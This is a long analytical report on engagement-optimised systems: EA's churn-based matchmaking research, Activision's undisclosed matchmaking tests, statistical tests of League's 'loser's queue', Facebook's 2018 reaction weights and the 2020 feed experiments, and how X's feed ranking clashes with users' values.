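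risk(i, j) = Σₒ P(o) · [cᵢ(o) + cⱼ(o)]

P(o) is the probability of result o, based on the two players' skill ratings, and cᵢ(o) and cⱼ(o) are their risks of quitting after that result. An algorithm then pairs all the waiting players to minimize the total risk.

The risks depend on recent results. In one of EA's games, the share of players who stopped for at least a week varied with their last three matches:

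| Last three results, latest on the right | Share who stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose four people are waiting. Ann and Ben are strong players who have each lost their last two matches. Cat and Dan are weaker players who have each won their last two. A strong player beats a weaker one 80% of the time, and there are no draws.

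Even matches would pair Ann with Ben and Cat with Dan. One of Ann and Ben wins and the other loses, so their risks add up to 2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8. For Cat and Dan the sum is 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6, for a total of 16.4.

The alternative is to pair Ann with Cat and Ben with Dan. In each match, the risks add up to 7.6 if the stronger player wins and 8.8 if the weaker one does, a weighted average of 7.84. The total for both matches is 15.68, so the system would choose the uneven pairings, and Cat and Dan would probably lose. The benefit to the company is small, since the expected number of people who quit falls from 0.164 to 0.157.

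If Ann and Ben were the weaker pair instead, the uneven matches would have a total risk of 17.12, so the system would keep the even ones. With these figures, prolonging a losing streak does not lower the total risk. The system favors matches that end one, even if a player who has been winning has to lose.

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues simulated pools of 100 to 500 waiting players using data from 36.9 million one-on-one matches. In pools of 200 or more, their system kept between 0.3% and 1.1% more players for the next eight hours than matching by skill did. In the smallest pool it kept slightly fewer, which they thought might be due to chance and the limited choice of opponents.

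The simulation is weak evidence of how real players would react. The system chose matches using the same model that determined which simulated players quit, so it had an enormous advantage. For the upcoming match, the model also accounted only for whether a player won, lost or drew. A narrow defeat therefore counted the same as a humiliating one, although avoiding humiliating defeats is a main reason for making matches even.

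The paper shows that people at a large publisher worked out how to match players for engagement, and that the objective could equally be playing time or spending. It describes no use of the system in a live game, so it does not show that EA or any other company ever did this to its customers.

### Activision's experiments on its players

In early 2024, Activision tested looser skill matching on half the North American players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III* and left skill matching unchanged for the other half. The looser version still used skill as a factor. The test ran for a month, and Activision did not tell players about it, according to VGC's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024).

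Activision divided the players with looser matching into ten equal groups by skill and compared them with players whose matching had not changed. Fewer players in the nine less skilled groups came back within 14 days, while more of the top 10% did. Quitting mid-match rose significantly among 80% of players and fell meaningfully only in the top group. One-sided matches became more common for everyone. The weakest 20–30% got fewer kills per minute, the top 10% got more, and the rest saw no significant change.

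Looser matching helped the best players at the expense of most others, because the best players met weaker opponents more often. In another test, Activision tightened skill matching. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse time, and the company did not adopt the change. If Activision had only wanted to reduce quitting, it would probably have adopted it.

Press reports made the effects of the first test sound much larger than they were. GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* put the increase in quitting at 80%, but quitting rose by an unspecified amount among 80% of players. TweakTown's *Activision ran a secret experiment with 50% of Call of Duty's players* made the same kind of mistake when it reported that returns were down by 90%. Activision acknowledges that the effect on returns may appear small. It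 also warned that weaker players would leave, then average ones, until only experts remained, but a month-long test cannot confirm that forecast.

The results also call for caution because Activision designed the test, chose the measures and published the findings, and it profits when people keep playing. The company says that friends playing together in parties can mix the groups in some of its experiments and complicate the analysis. Still, comparing two versions over the same month is a good design, and quitting halfway through a match is a fairly clear sign of displeasure. Activision says that surveyed players report less fun when quit rates are higher.

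Many players prefer looser matching. According to PC Gamer, they argue that it allows a wider range of experiences, including matches where they are far better than their opponents and others where they lose badly. A player might reasonably want that variety even if it meant leaving a few bad matches early.

*Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* used "open" matchmaking, which gave little weight to skill, until it switched to a new system in July 2026. PCGamesN's *Modern Warfare 4 reopens the skill-based matchmaking can of worms* says the developers reported that quitting had since fallen in every skill group, and by 41% for more than half of players. This is weaker evidence than the 2024 test because it compares different periods, and because the new system also changed how teams were balanced and how matches stayed full. VICE's *Call of Duty Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Launches Without Open Matchmaking*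 reports that the next game came out in October without the open option. Some players complained about long waits and exhaustingly competitive matches, but it was unclear whether the matchmaking system was to blame.

### The loser's queue

Many League players believe in a "loser's queue". Mein-MMO's *LoL* describes the theory that the game deliberately gives weak teammates to people on a losing streak and helps people on a winning streak win again, to keep both groups playing.

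Woznicki writes in *Does LoL Have 'Losers Queue'?* that the usual evidence for a losers queue is a screenshot of a lost match in which one player did very well and the other four did badly. Such matches do happen, but every losing team has a best player, who has more reason than the other four to post the result. A collection of these screenshots therefore cannot show whether such matches happen more often than they would by chance.

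Riot has denied the theory for years. In 2018, it said that most teams had an expected win rate within one percentage point of 50%, and that nothing in the system forced weaker teammates on anyone. It also said that a winning streak seems to bring worse teammates because players meet stronger opponents as their ratings rise and stop being the standout player on their team. In this sense players are right that winning makes later matches harder to win, but this must happen in any system that aims for even matches.

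Matt Leung-Harrison, a senior designer at Riot, repeated the denial in February 2024. According to EarlyGame, he asked why Riot wouldn't instead give losing players good teammates so that they stopped losing. The quitting rates from EA's game support this argument, but his others are less convincing. Dot Esports' *Get good* quotes him as saying that the enemy team has five people who might give up and yours has only four, so a player who never gives up should come out ahead over time. That is true if the software assigns teammates impartially, which believers in the loser's queue dispute. He also told players to look at their own mistakes, but GameRiv's *Riot Claims Loser’s Queue Does Not Exist In League of Legends* argues that opponents make hundreds of mistakes too.

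The suspicion returned in August 2026. Sheep Esports' *Does Duo Queue put you at a disadvantage in Ranked?* (2026) reports that Leung-Harrison confirmed a hidden adjustment for pairs of friends who play together at higher ranks. They get slightly harder matches because they can coordinate better than strangers. This shows that League's matchmaking does more than compare individual ratings, but it is not evidence of a loser's queue, because the stated purpose of the adjustment is to make the odds more even.

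### Testing for forced streaks

If a loser's queue existed, a loss would make another loss more likely, and players' results should show this. *A bit of theory*, by the player renecotyfanboy, describes a test of this on about 178,500 League games, 85 from each of 2,100 players. The sample matched the distribution of ranks in the game. The analysis used Markov chains, in which the chance of winning depends on the last few results, and compared versions that included different numbers of past games.

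The model that looked back only one game fitted best. In *Application to true data*, renecotyfanboy reports that players won 50.12% of games after a win and 49.40% after a loss, each with a margin of 0.17 percentage points. Compared with even odds, that is about one extra loss per 170 games played after a loss. Streak lengths also matched this nearly random model's predictions.

This small difference could arise even if no game affected the next. Suppose half the players win 54% of their games and the other half win 46%, with every game independent. Players would win 50.32% of games after a win and 49.68% after a loss, because the better players play 54% of the games that follow a win and 46% of those that follow a loss. Frustration after a loss is another possible cause. Deng, Trepanowski and colleagues analysed 597,680 matches from top League players in *Streaks and Coping* and also found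 only small links between streaks and performance.

The method could have detected a loser's queue. In renecotyfanboy's simulated games, it found both an obvious version and a subtler one that gave long streaks to only some players, using about 35,000 games or fewer. But it cannot show whether the teams in a particular match were fair. The sample also included only people who had played at least 200 games that season, so it would miss anyone who quit earlier because of a losing streak. A rare or weak manipulation is therefore still possible, but the one that players describe is unlikely.

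### How often chance produces six straight losses

Losing six games in a row can happen by chance, even though it feels like proof that something is wrong. At even odds, the chance of losing any particular six games is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. But over 100 games, a six-game streak could start at any of 95 points, so the chance of having at least one is much higher.

To find the chance of at least one such streak, let q(n) be the probability of playing n games without six straight losses. Then:

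q(n) = q(n−1)/2 + q(n−2)/4 + q(n−3)/8 + q(n−4)/16 + q(n−5)/32 + q(n−6)/64

Each term covers one possible position for the first win. The player wins the first game with probability 1/2, loses one and then wins with probability 1/4, and so on, up to five losses followed by a win. After that win, the count of consecutive losses restarts at zero for the remaining games. For fewer than six games, q(n) is 1. Calculating each later value from the earlier ones gives q(100) ≈ 0.454, so the chance of six straight losses somewhere in 100 games is about 54.6%.

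Even if every match were perfectly fair, slightly more than half of players would have such a streak, and about 4% would lose ten in a row. In a game with millions of players, that is enough to produce many sincere complaints on forums.

Real streaks can be more common for innocent reasons. Someone whose rating is too high might win only 40% of their games until it falls, which raises the chance of losing the next six from 1.6% at even odds to 4.7%. A rating is most likely to be too high after a break, or early in a season if the company has reset the hidden ratings. Riot reset them in January 2026, and PCGamesN's *Riot moves to stamp out League of Legends duo queue abuse* reports that the two teams' visible ranks could then look rather unbalanced.

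### Why the suspicion persists

Players have good reasons to be suspicious, even though the evidence for a loser's queue is poor. Game companies earn more when people keep playing, EA's researchers published a method for matching players to keep them playing, and Activision changed matchmaking for half of a continent's players without telling them. A player who sees only the result and a few visible ranks cannot tell whether a bad match was deliberate, caused by few people being online, or bad luck.

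Neither Riot's denial nor win and loss records alone can settle whether it manipulates matchmaking, since a system could influence spending or playing time without creating long streaks. Riot could make its denial easier to check by publishing the predicted odds and hidden ratings after each match. Outsiders could then test whether teams with a predicted 50% chance of winning won about half their games, and whether players on losing streaks got worse odds than other players.

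## Facebook's ranking change of 2018

For years, Facebook's users couldn't see how the company chose what appeared in their feeds. In 2021, a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and news organisations published many of the details. These included the points Facebook gave to likes, comments and angry-face reactions after it overhauled its feed in January 2018. Facebook had said the overhaul would strengthen ties between friends and family, but some of its own researchers concluded that it rewarded outrage.

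### Why Facebook changed the feed

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared (passed on other people's posts) less and less during 2017. They had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents, reports that Facebook's teams never fully worked out why. The teams suspected that professional videos and articles were part of the problem, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

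Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave a different reason in public. He said research had found that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Facebook would therefore favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He expected people to spend less time on the site but find that time more valuable.

The two motives are compatible because, as an employee pointed out in an internal training video, people may leave a service that makes them feel worse. Facebook's proxy for meaningful interaction was a count that gave some kinds of interaction more points than others.

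Facebook chose the points in little more than a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same documents. To set them, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how much more their authors would then post.

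The surveys found that people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet Facebook still counted a plain reshare as five likes. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that a good deal of research had gone into MSI, that the company had run three tests on some of its users before the launch, and that likes, comments and shares had already counted in the ranking.

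### Points for likes, reactions and comments

These were the main values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, or a photo or video in the case of shares and messages. The definition took no account of tone, so a five-word insult could earn as many points as five words of sympathy. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for the closeness of the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers:

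points = r · Σₖ wₖ nₖ

Here nₖ is the number of interactions of type k, wₖ is the number of points for each one, and r is the multiplier for closeness. The company measured its success by the points and arranged the feed to produce as many of them as possible. To do that, the software had to predict the interactions, much as X's does.

Suppose Facebook shows two posts to 1,000 people each. One is a photo of a sunset, which many people like and few discuss. The other accuses the town's teachers of being lazy. With invented numbers of interactions, the points work out like this:

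| | Sunset | Attack on teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 120 | 30 |
| Reactions | 20 "love" | 25 "angry" |
| Plain reshares | 2 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 4 | 20 |
| Total interactions | 146 | 85 |
| Points | 350 | 805 |

The attack gets more than twice as many points as the sunset, even though the sunset gets far more interactions and nearly all of them are friendly. Comments account for 600 of the attack's 805 points. If angry reactions counted for nothing, it would still have 680. With the other values unchanged, the attack stays ahead unless a significant comment is worth less than about 1.6 points.

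The closeness multiplier could reverse the order. If friends' interactions count in full and only strangers argue about the teachers, the attack post drops to about 242 points and falls behind the sunset post. If members of a town group argue instead, it gets about 403 points and stays ahead. The system therefore gave some protection against arguments between strangers, but less against arguments between people who knew one another.

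By Facebook's own measures, the meaningful social interactions (MSI) change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, time spent looking at the feed had risen. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

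When Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Like the boat that circled to hit targets, the feed could raise its score without doing more of what the score was meant to reward. The meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking also reduced the number of daily Android users in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it was no longer an effective way to get people to open Facebook more often.

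### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was going viral. He gave the example of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their posts do poorly.

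Peretti had a stake in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's researchers found that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments also got more clicks, and they found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could produce both, but the pattern suggests that publishers had something to gain from provoking people.

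Political parties in Europe complained to Facebook that the 2018 ranking change rewarded negative posts. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

A party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own negative campaigning. Still, these complaints are better evidence that parties adapted to the ranking change than a general rise in hostility would be, because the parties described their own decisions, while hostility can rise for other reasons. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% increase in the share of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but that increase followed clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could easily explain much of it.

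Not every provocative publisher benefited either. Breitbart, a combative right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, while ABC News lost 12%. MSI favoured posts by friends and family over those by publishers, so a publisher could lose readers overall even if its most divisive posts outperformed the rest. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found that articles about abortion, religion and guns became more prominent after the change, and that Fox News drew the most angry reactions.

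Researchers outside the company have tried to measure how posts by pages and groups changed. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, asked 1,115 American users which pages and groups they followed, then collected 193 million posts from a sample of them. They used earlier trends to predict the political share of posts had the 2018 change not happened. The actual share was 15.5% higher than predicted in the year after the change and 22.1% higher by the fourth year. These increases are relative, so the first would raise a political share of 18%, the study's average, to about 21%.

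The number of political posts barely changed, so the share rose because there were fewer posts about other things. Zaman and colleagues suggest that ranking filtered out non-political posts that attracted little discussion. But their data covers what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed people in their feeds. A simpler explanation is that pages stopped publishing some of the posts that no longer reached many people. The estimate also depends on how well the earlier trends predicted years that included an impeachment, a pandemic and a presidential election.

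Clementson (2026) generalises the point in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. He argues that ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the messages available to everyone gradually change. His argument fits what the parties told Facebook, but it isn't an experiment and doesn't establish how large the effect is.

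*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a mathematical model in which users' behaviour affects a post's visibility and its visibility affects their behaviour. In the model, giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation. Researchers would need more detailed data than they have to find out how much this happened on Facebook. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) tracks engagement with news before and after the 2018 change, but does not establish how much the weights contributed to the differences.

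### Later changes to the weights

Facebook's researchers traced part of the problem to reshares. They found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common in reshared posts. A feature called downstream MSI made the problem worse by raising a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user might therefore see a post partly because strangers were likely to argue about it later.

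In early tests, reducing this feature for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test this but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. The company was now protecting its proxy measure even though this partly undermined the purpose he had announced in 2018.

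*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in The Washington Post, reports that Facebook made every reaction emoji, including "angry", worth five likes in 2017, before it introduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). Facebook cut the value to four during 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

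Angry reactions were a small part of the total, as Facebook's defenders point out, but they were not spread evenly. A 2020 document counted 11 billion "love" reactions a week and 429 million "angry" ones, or about 26 to one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that "love" therefore had far more influence on which posts the feed promoted. That is true of the feed as a whole, but in 2019 company researchers found angry reactions much more often on toxic political posts and on misinformation about politics and health. The weight given to angry reactions therefore mattered most for the posts that worried people.

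When Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is some of the best evidence in the documents that a weight affected what people saw. But Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the reductions, and Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

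Other parts of the formula could cancel out attempts to make the feed safer. Facebook often halved the score of a post that its software classified as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score usually moved it well down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and the few posts that reached a billion could lose half their score and still appear at the top.

Users couldn't know how their clicks would affect their feeds. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction on posts they disliked, but at the time this made the feed show them more posts like those. Someone who followed his advice and then saw more infuriating posts might have concluded that infuriating people had become more common.

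Andy Stone, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company, Meta, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for the whole problem, but it does not address the researchers' narrower complaint that the points encouraged publishers and parties to post more divisive material. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering that complaint. He said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to reduce the harm.

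### Experiments during the 2020 election

The leaked documents mostly cover what Facebook promoted and what people posted. To find out how the feed affected users' opinions, Meta and academic researchers ran several experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. They changed the feeds of consenting American adults from 24 September to 23 December and surveyed them before and after the vote.

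The samples were large. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 people, recruited through invitations at the top of their Facebook feeds. The experiment reduced posts from sources that shared a user's politics.

The experiment most relevant to ranking is reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). It compared Facebook and Instagram users who were given a reverse-chronological feed with users who kept the usual ranking. Those with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

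Removing the ranking had mixed effects on content. On both platforms, people with chronological feeds saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. A likely reason for the increase in political content is that news pages and political groups post often, which gives them more space in a feed sorted by time.

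Another experiment removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months without changing the ranking. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. This supports the company researchers' suspicion of reshares. But participants also knew less about the news afterwards, so reshares had been spreading useful information too.

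None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. According to Cunningham's (2023) essay on the experiments, the estimates were all smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, with margins of error of about 0.03 either way. By a rough conversion from the long-running survey figures he cites, 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.7 of a point on a 100-point scale. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large, quick effect on the people whose feeds changed.

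### Emergency measures during the study

Meta's measures to calm its platforms after the election overlapped with the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Some of these made news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Lowering a post's rank can have little effect in a feed sorted by time, so such changes would have improved the ranked feed more than the chronological one.

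Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with ranking than without it. Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election.

The ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was about 41% lower than the chronological feed's. If emergency measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, a rough calculation suggests it would still have been about 22% lower without them.

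The true correction could be larger or smaller. The drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, which makes the correction too large. But false claims about the election were probably surging at the time, so the measures' effect may have been larger than 24%. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with at least two reports against them.

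The timing of the measures is also unclear. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One measure lowered the rank of posts with keywords linked to claims of voter fraud, and Meta withdrew it on 30 November. Another lowered posts in proportion to the software's estimate of how likely they were to contain hate speech or incitement, and Meta withdrew it in early December. Meta restored both after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, by which time the experiment was over.

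Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results, and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might produce different results. But Bagchi and colleagues had already argued that the ranking system used for comparison changed during the study. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal *Science*, which had published the experiment, accepted in an editorial that the emergency measures might have affected the experiment's conclusions.

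The experiment soundly compares the two feeds as they were in those three months, but the critics are right that it can't establish that Facebook's ranking normally reduces exposure to untrustworthy material. Their evidence is less relevant to the finding that attitudes didn't change, because it concerns what people saw and not how they responded. Nobody tested whether an ordinary ranked feed would have affected opinions differently from the calmer one.

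### What the experiments could not test

The experiments did not test the 2018 change either. They compared the ranking used in late 2020 with no ranking, or with no reshares, and by then Facebook had revised the weights several times. It had reduced downstream MSI for political posts that spring and stopped counting angry reactions at about the time the experiments began. Comparing the 2017 weights with those of early 2018 would have been more informative about MSI, at least if the comparison had measured what users saw and how they felt as well as how active they were.

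The experiments that gave a few thousand people a chronological feed changed only those people's feeds, while publishers, parties and most of the participants' friends carried on as before. A party that had learned to write angry posts for the ranked feed therefore had no reason to stop. Munger, in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, argues that audience feedback to the people who produce content is by far the largest effect of social media, and that these experiments did not measure it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter, makes the same point about the experiments' scope.

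Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on affective polarisation is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure, because they had run for only about six weeks, on average, when people answered the survey, changed only part of what those people saw, and did not change their friends' feeds. If the experiments missed an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, the total could be 0.3 to 0.6, a substantial part of the rise of about 1.1 in the United States over 40 years.

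That calculation shows only what the experiments do not rule out. Cunningham himself doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. In the United States, polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries with social media have not had a similar rise.

The choice of survey questions may also have hidden some effects. Tech Policy Press describes an internal Facebook study, with a larger sample, in which big ranking changes had no measurable effect on users' overall sense of meaning or well-being. The study's researchers recommended asking about specific experiences instead, such as whether someone had recently seen a particular kind of upsetting post. A person can remember several bad experiences in a feed without feeling any different about the opposing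 party.

Results from the 2020 project are still appearing. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure to untrustworthy sources was concentrated and had no effects on attitudes. The study covers the same election period, so it can't show what happens under other ranking systems.

### Ranking since 2021

In 2021, Facebook began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Zaman and colleagues found that the change hardly affected what pages and groups published. The number of political posts fell by about half a percent, and the proportion of posts that were political did not detectably change. However, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased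 News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in how visible news was to users to ranking changes in those years.

Meta partly reversed this policy in January 2025. It announced that it would treat political posts from the people and pages a user follows more like other posts, and rank them using signals such as likes and views. The leaked weights don't show how much each signal counts in 2026, because they date from 2021 or earlier, and Facebook had changed the value of an angry reaction three times in the three years before that.

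## X's For You feed and what its users say they want

On Facebook, an angry comment could earn a post as many points as a kind one, and replies have had a similar effect on X (called Twitter until July 2023). X is easier for outsiders to study because, in 2023 and 2024, users could choose between "For You", which ranked posts by predicted engagement, and "Following", which showed posts from accounts they followed. Volunteers could install a browser extension that recorded both feeds, so researchers could compare them without the company's help.

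### How an angry reply becomes a sign of interest

If a user replies to a post by a politician she can't stand and calls it a disgrace, the software records the reply. The model then predicts a higher chance that she will reply to similar posts, which raises their scores. A predicted reply adds the same amount to a post's score whether the reply would be furious or friendly.

Replies could also count for far more than likes. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply was worth up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. With that weight and some invented probabilities, two posts might score as follows:

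| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post she agrees with | 10% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154 |
| Post that infuriates her | 1% | 1% | 0.01 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.280 |

The infuriating post ranks higher, even though she is ten times less likely to like it. If she replies to it, the next prediction rises further. She could lower the score by pressing "not interested" or blocking the author, but she may not think to do so while arguing.

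Giving replies extra weight could be reasonable, because they take more effort than likes, people often reply to friends, and some people enjoy a good argument. But it makes sense only if users want to see more of the posts they reply to, and the platform can't learn that from counting replies.

### Angrier posts, and political posts that users did not want

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American users in February 2023 what they wanted to see. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, covering the screen so that nobody could read them in advance. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed.

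Participants then rated the twenty or so posts, mixed together in random order. For each one, they said which emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also judged its leaning and whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings in the chronological feed varied.

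| Rating | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

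If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average post in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of posts in the chronological feed. By the same conversion, users would prefer the average ranked post to about 52% of chronological posts, but when comparing only political posts, the figure would be just 43%.

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they preferred the political posts in the chronological one. The overall preference is evidence against the idea that ranking simply gives people what they dislike. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with ranking. Their behaviour therefore favoured the ranked feed for political and other posts alike, whereas the preference they stated was slight and did not extend to political posts.

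Readers of the ranked feed felt more of all four emotions in the survey. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test their ranking for its ability to bring users back.

The study has several limitations. Its participants came from an online crowd-working site and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated every post, although people normally scroll past many. They also reported their feelings about the other political side right after reading each post, and those feelings may have faded later.

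The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking. Ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted, so some of its effect was present in the chronological feed.

### Personal values and promoted values

Asking people about individual posts is slow, and their answers may depend on their mood. Epstein and colleagues instead asked 715 American users about their general values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition, tolerance and achievement. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected posts from the accounts these people followed and recorded which of those posts X promoted in For You. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed.

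The researchers then compared two orderings of the 19 values, one by their importance to the user and the other by how much X promoted posts expressing them. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two orderings. ρ is 1 if the orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a person ranks caring first, then tolerance, tradition and obedience to rules. If a feed promotes obedience most and keeps the other three in the same order, Σd² is 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, and ρ is −0.2.

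The average for X's promotion was −0.15, a weak clash and far from a reversal. People's values matched the posts of the accounts they followed fairly well, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The results for what X promoted, and for what users did, varied by party:

| Users' values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
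| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they thought X promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The feed clashed with Democrats' values much more than with Republicans'. In a second round of the study, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence for a party gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that the feed clashes with every user's values. Both groups also thought the feed fitted their values better than it did.

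The study covers only how X chose among posts from accounts users followed. For You also includes posts from other accounts, which might fit users' values better or worse.

### Replies, likes and a missing test

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values. Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that didn't match their values, while Republicans' replies leaned slightly towards posts that did. Press accounts have often missed this difference between replies and other engagement. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement.

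404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) separates replies from likes. However, its headline and Engadget's, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, describe the promoted posts as ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke. The researchers measured values, and a calm post praising tradition can clash with a reader's values without provoking anyone.

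Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, that X weights those replies heavily, and that the feed then shows them more such posts. This is possible even though replies were 6.8% of the recorded engagement. If each reply counted 27 times as much as any other action, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total.

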